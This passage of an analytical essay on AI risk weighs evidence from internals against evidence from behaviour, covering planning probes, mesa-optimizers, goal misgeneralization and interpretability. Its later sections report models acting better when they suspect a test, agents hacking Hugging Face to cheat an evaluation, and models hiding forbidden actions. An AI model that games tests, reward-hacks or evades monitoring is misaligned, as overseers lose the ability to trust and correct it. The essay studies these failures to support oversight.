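So the arrows help to cause what the network will do, as well as describing it. They also appeared during training at about the time the network began to benefit from extra thinking time.

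The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which a bad route disappears. Bush and colleagues also didn't look for a utility function. The network may compare routes by an internal score, or it may have learned a procedure for connecting boxes to targets that never assigns a number to an outcome. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of another design and in a simplified version of *Pac-Man*, but they say it is still unknown whether networks in general learn to plan.

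### Maps and plans in a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. Arghal and colleagues gave the model a text picture of a grid and told it to walk to a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and in layout from open floors to mazes.

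When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect it had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having. A planner that pursued only the goal would not have made the detour, so the model's behavior seems to combine the goal in its instructions with habits from elsewhere.

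The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the model's "cognitive map" by reading from its internal numbers whether it represented each square as a wall, open floor, the goal or its own position. The best probes were right about 70–75% of the time. They were poor at locating walls but usually placed the goal and the model within two squares of their true positions. A simpler kind of probe got only 39% of squares right on the 11 by 11 grids, which suggests that the model stores the map in a complicated form.

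On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best ones according to its decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been correct on the map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But these figures are hard to judge by themselves, because when the goal lies diagonally across an open floor, two of the four possible moves are equally good, and even a random move will often fit the map. The model's moves also matched the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87%. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurry map to one position each for the goal and the model.

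Another probe tried to read the model's next ten moves all at once, so that the probe couldn't build up a plan from its own earlier answers. The figures below are for the version that did best overall.

| Moves predicted correctly | Before written reasoning | After written reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the first five moves | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

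Before the model writes out its reasoning, its internal numbers contain a little information about the next several moves. Afterward, they contain more about the next move and less about later ones. The probes' accuracy in reading the map also falls, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. The model may no longer need the whole map once it has decided what to do.

Unlike the Sokoban study, this one didn't establish that the map or the plans cause the model's behavior. Replacing internal numbers in a single layer didn't change the model's choices; the researchers had to replace them in every layer at once, and even that worked only at certain places in the text. So the probes show what information is present, but not which parts of it the model uses.

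Other language models show some evidence of planning. Arghal and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Lindsey and colleagues from 2025, in which models chose later words before writing the words that led up to them. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which notices and corrects mistakes in its written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing can compare several plans in its text, even if no single pass through its network does so.

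GPT-OSS-20B is far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, and a grid is much simpler than the settings in which those models work. The Sokoban method would also be hard to apply to them. Bush and colleagues could guess what a plan would look like because Sokoban involves only where the player walks and where the boxes go. It is not obvious which facts to look for inside a model that spends a day on a software project.

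## Should claims about risk rest on architecture or on behavior?

A claim that an AI system is dangerous may be about its internal procedure, such as a search for the action that best serves some goal, or about what the system does, whatever its procedure. Harm comes from what a system does, so claims about risk are ultimately about behavior. But people can observe only a small part of what a capable system might do, and knowing how it works internally is often the best way to predict the rest.

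### Defining an optimizer by its insides

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Two systems can therefore behave identically even though only one is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer searched for a way to do that and the cap didn't.

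Training is a search, because it adjusts a network's parameters to improve a score. The resulting network may only have habits that happened to score well, or it may run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer, and they call the aim of that search the mesa-objective. Programmers choose only the score, and training favors any mesa-objective that leads to good scores on the training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

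Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioral objective, which is whatever a system's actions appear to serve. They accept that everything has one, even a brick, though a brick's may be only a trivial utility function. They are interested in the mesa-objective because an optimizer uses it to compute its actions, so the optimizer should keep working toward it when circumstances change. Suppose a network earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. Searching for doors and searching for red things earn the same reward in training. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, a network that searches for red things will use the skills it learned in training to reach the furniture.

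Shah has a related reason to care about what a system represents. He thinks the familiar warnings about utility maximizers are about goal-directed systems or systems that explicitly maximize a reward. He expects that explicit utility functions will be fairly simple and that simple ones will usually lead to goal-directed behavior.

Neither argument works for every explicit search. A navigation app searches for the route with the shortest travel time, which makes it an optimizer by Hubinger's definition. It wouldn't resist deletion, because its only options are routes on a map. One could also write a program that stores the trivial utility function for twitching, compares the scores of all its possible movements, and twitches. Nor does an explicit function have to be simple, since a learned reward model can have billions of parameters. So we also have to know which options the search covers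 and what its objective is about. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

### Ngo's comparison with health points

Ngo raised a more general difficulty in a comment on Grace's essay. He calls an account of utility maximization behavioral if it defines the utility function purely by what the agent does. Shah's result shows that such an account can't explain what it is to have a goal, because it applies to every agent. Grace had replied that coherence also depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, and Ngo asked what those are. In a footnote, she had suggested that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but this again describes behavior. Ngo wants a cognitive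 account that explains what part concepts, instincts and desires play in an agent's thinking, though he doesn't believe anyone has one.

He compares expected utility to health points in video games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage. But an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would be ignoring the cells and metabolism that a liver depends on.

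Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the comparison could favor the theorems. He argued that a proof that the best way to decide which patients to treat first involves a points system would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that points could help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists, but he did not agree that they could help anyone design a liver. A third participant hoped that the right restrictions on utility functions would capture most of what matters about goals. Ngo doubted this because early AI researchers spent decades trying to turn concepts into mathematics, with little success.

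Ngo's distinction helps interpret the experiments. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models summarize which outcomes a model ranks higher, much like points for setting priorities. Anyone who uses these utilities to predict that a model will resist being switched off also needs to know how the ranking affects what the model does.

In the same discussion, Grace suggested distinguishing weak goals from strong ones. An agent has weak goals if it has some drive toward something at least some of the time, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She and Shah agreed that coherence arguments concern only the step from weak goals to strong ones, and don't show that an intelligent system has even weak goals. Shah thought that whether a system had weak goals depended on how people built it. In 2021 he considered it questionable whether GPT-3, an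 early large language model, cared about anything.

### Two systems that always act alike

The argument for basing claims about risk on behavior is that two systems that would do the same thing in every possible situation would also do the same harm. A lookup table that copies everything a hostile planner would do is as dangerous as the planner. Claims about behavior also don't require a definition of search or of a goal. A regulator can forbid a system from breaking into other people's computers without a theory of why it might do so.

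Tests can cover only a few of the situations a system will face in use. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If it failed on average once in every 1,000 tasks, it would have only a 5% chance of doing that, so the testers can be fairly confident that it fails less often. But at a million tasks a day, it could still fail almost 1,000 times daily. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million tasks, they would need about three million tests without a failure. Both calculations assume that people will use the system for the same range of tasks that the tests covered.

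*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard early example of what can go wrong outside that range. The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so nobody could have distinguished a network that went for coins from one that went right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the network generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies competently. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

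They found similar results in other games:

- In mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, a network learned to go to that corner, and it kept going there when the cheese was somewhere else.
- A network that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't determine which choice was right.
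- Another network earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

More varied training helps. When the researchers moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, the network went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the network look for them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a network that kept learning on levels where the coin had moved and learned to pursue it, even though it received no rewards there. In each case, someone had already realized that the coin and the end of the level could be in different places. With a more complicated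 task, developers may not know which two things they need to separate in training.

Looking inside the network would probably not have revealed its goal. The training method used two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how many points are still to come. Anyone searching for a utility function would probably have picked the critic, which gave high values to the end of the level whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then built levels in which the player could walk through the end wall. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so an actor that maximized this value would have stopped there. But the trained actor went through and continued to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic guides the actor during training, but the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates when choosing a move. A number that looks like a utility helps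 us predict a system's behavior only if the system uses that number to choose.

Langosco and colleagues also don't mention internal search in their definition. They use Orseau and colleagues' method to check whether a system still acts like an agent in the new environment. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, and one that got stuck had a probability of about 7%. A network with only habits could pass this check and do damage, but a claim about risk that covered only mesa-optimizers would not apply to it.

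### Systems that can tell when they are being tested

Language models can now sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use, which the CoinRun network couldn't do. This ability makes their good behavior in tests weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses a 2025 example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's tests for misbehavior but often remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion and reran the tests, the model misbehaved more often. A model may also have the suspicion without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found this in Claude Opus 4.6 when they examined its internal activity before release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

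A good score also may not show how a system earned it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), they were trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect the signal as it happens. These probes are most useful when the result looks the same either way, such as when a program passes all its tests and nobody can easily tell whether the model solved the problem or found a trick.

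In these cases, researchers who knew something about a model's internals still needed behavioral tests. They suppressed an internal signal to make Sonnet 4.5 less suspicious, then ran tests to see how it behaved.

### Is architecture only evidence?

Architecture matters mainly as evidence about behavior that nobody has tested. It also matters because two systems with the same policy can differ in how easily people can change them.

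The delivery robot that calculates expected utilities and the one that runs a single line of code choose the same route every day. If their owner raises the value of a 20-minute delivery from 7 to 9, she changes one number in the first robot, which then takes the road whenever the chance that the bridge is up is above 10%, rather than 30%. The second robot contains no such number, so someone has to work out the new threshold and rewrite the line.

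This matters little for one bridge but a great deal for a planner that can handle thousands of situations. Changing the planner's goal redirects all its skill at once, whether the owner or a thief makes the change. A lookup table with the same behavior would need new entries in an enormous number of rows. The retargetability theorems concern the same kind of flexibility. Two networks that act alike today may also respond differently to further training, because training adjusts their internals. A few corrections might remove a bad habit from one network but only teach the other when to hide it.

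Architecture also affects how much each copy of an agent costs to run. That cost limits how many copies people will run, and a thousand copies can do more damage than one.

Someone who bases claims about risk on behavior could reply that these are differences in behavior too. If edits and further training count as "situations", the two delivery robots don't act alike in every possible situation, because they respond differently when the owner wants a new trade-off. This reply is fair and preserves the principle. But a policy in the usual sense doesn't specify what happens when someone rewrites the system. Testing a system's answers won't reveal how it would respond to being rewritten, so testers have to rewrite some copies and observe the results.

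### Can designers leave the goal out?

If explicit maximization is dangerous, developers could try to build capable systems without it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler suggested meeting the demand for AI with many separate services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, with limited time and resources. Some services would help develop others, so technology could advance quickly without a single agent with long-term plans. Drexler also argued that a system made of rational agents needn't maximize any utility function as a whole, since there is no standard way to combine their separate utilities.

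Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but not act. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories, weighted by their probability, to answer questions. It could help with research and act as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high.

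An obvious objection is that people can turn such systems into agents with little extra work. Calculating expected utilities takes probabilities and utilities, and a good predictor already supplies the probabilities. To make a delivery robot, its owner needs to add only utilities for three outcomes and a short program that queries the predictor about each route and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. The whole system is then an explicit utility maximizer, although the predictor itself is unchanged. People can similarly combine bounded services into an agent, with one proposing plans, another criticizing them and a third carrying them out.

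They also have good reason to do it, because an agent saves them work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes AI systems that already browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents, often with little human help.

The objection doesn't show that the predictor is as dangerous as the agent. Without the short program, the predictor has no reason to protect itself, and developers can control who can connect it to what. The proposals therefore shift part of the problem from giving a system the right goals to controlling how people use it. Controlling use may be easier, especially if only a few organizations have the best predictors, but it gets harder as more people obtain them.

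A system designed without a goal may also acquire one in training. Hubinger and colleagues warn that training could produce a mesa-optimizer even if nobody wanted one, because searching is a good way to do the task. If a predictor earns a high score whenever its forecasts come true, training might favor forecasts that come true because people hear them. So the claim that a system is not an agent is about what training produced, and the designer's intention is only weak evidence for it.

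### How much can researchers read?

Checking whether a network is an optimizer in Hubinger's sense requires finding out how it computes its actions. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, once aimed to do this by breaking a network down into understandable parts and explaining how they work together. Two leading teams have since turned away from this goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to directly solving safety problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that can help within about 18 months.

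Lindsey also explains why the need has become more urgent. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Reading what a model writes is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

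Researchers have made more progress in translating a model's internal numbers into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model. One turns the numbers into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct them from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry much of the information in the numbers. But training doesn't reward the text for being true, so an explanation can read well and still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. They also had AI auditors investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Auditors with these translations did better than those using other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

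Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens" that reads out concepts from the middle layers of a network. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than earlier versions did.

Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding networks' internals in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because of a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that this evidence came mainly from ordinary design faults in an early image network and weak tools for studying it. After standard improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were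 easy to interpret. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he presents his general conclusion as a working hypothesis. If he is right, it may be possible to base claims about risk on a network's internals. But researchers could understand each neuron and still not know whether millions of them together carry out a search, or what that search is for.

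Current tools are better at finding something suspicious than at ruling it out. If a translation indicates that a model thinks it is being tested, and other methods give the same result, that is good evidence. If no translation refers to a hidden goal, the model may have none, or the tools may have failed to detect it.

### What evidence would each claim need?

A single example can show that a system is dangerous, but no number of examples can show that it is safe in every situation. One CoinRun level with the coin in the middle was enough to cast doubt on the network's goal, which 100,000 levels with the coin at the end could not have confirmed. Evidence about a system's internal workings is therefore more important for claiming that it is safe than for claiming that it is dangerous.

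| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system rarely causes harm in ordinary use | Many tests on the same range of tasks, and reason to think that it doesn't behave differently in tests |
| It will pursue the intended goal in new circumstances | Tests that separate this goal from others that fit its training |
| It is an optimizer in Hubinger's sense | Signs that it compares options by a stored objective and acts on the result, and that editing the objective changes its choices as predicted |
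| It has no goals of its own | A nearly complete account of how it chooses what to do, and tests of what it does when connected to tools and other programs |

The Sokoban experiments come closest to the evidence in the third row, because editing the network's plans changed its route, though the edits were to a plan rather than an objective. For the largest language models, nobody has published evidence of either kind that covers more than a small part of what the models do.

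Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, lists questions that people overseeing a model would like to answer, such as whether it has an objective that it wouldn't admit to if asked, and in which important situations it deliberately performs below its ability. He proposes training another AI system on the results of a very large number of experiments on the model to help answer them. This second system would have to turn each question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it, in a way that people have good reason to trust.

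The question about a hidden objective shows how much work the first of these steps involves. A model could be said to have a hidden objective if it repeatedly gives up some success at its assigned task to bring about a particular result, and denies this when asked. Testers could look for this behavior without knowing anything about the model's internals. But they would have to guess the result, or find a clue to it in the model's internal activity, before they could set up a situation in which the model had to choose between that result and its task.
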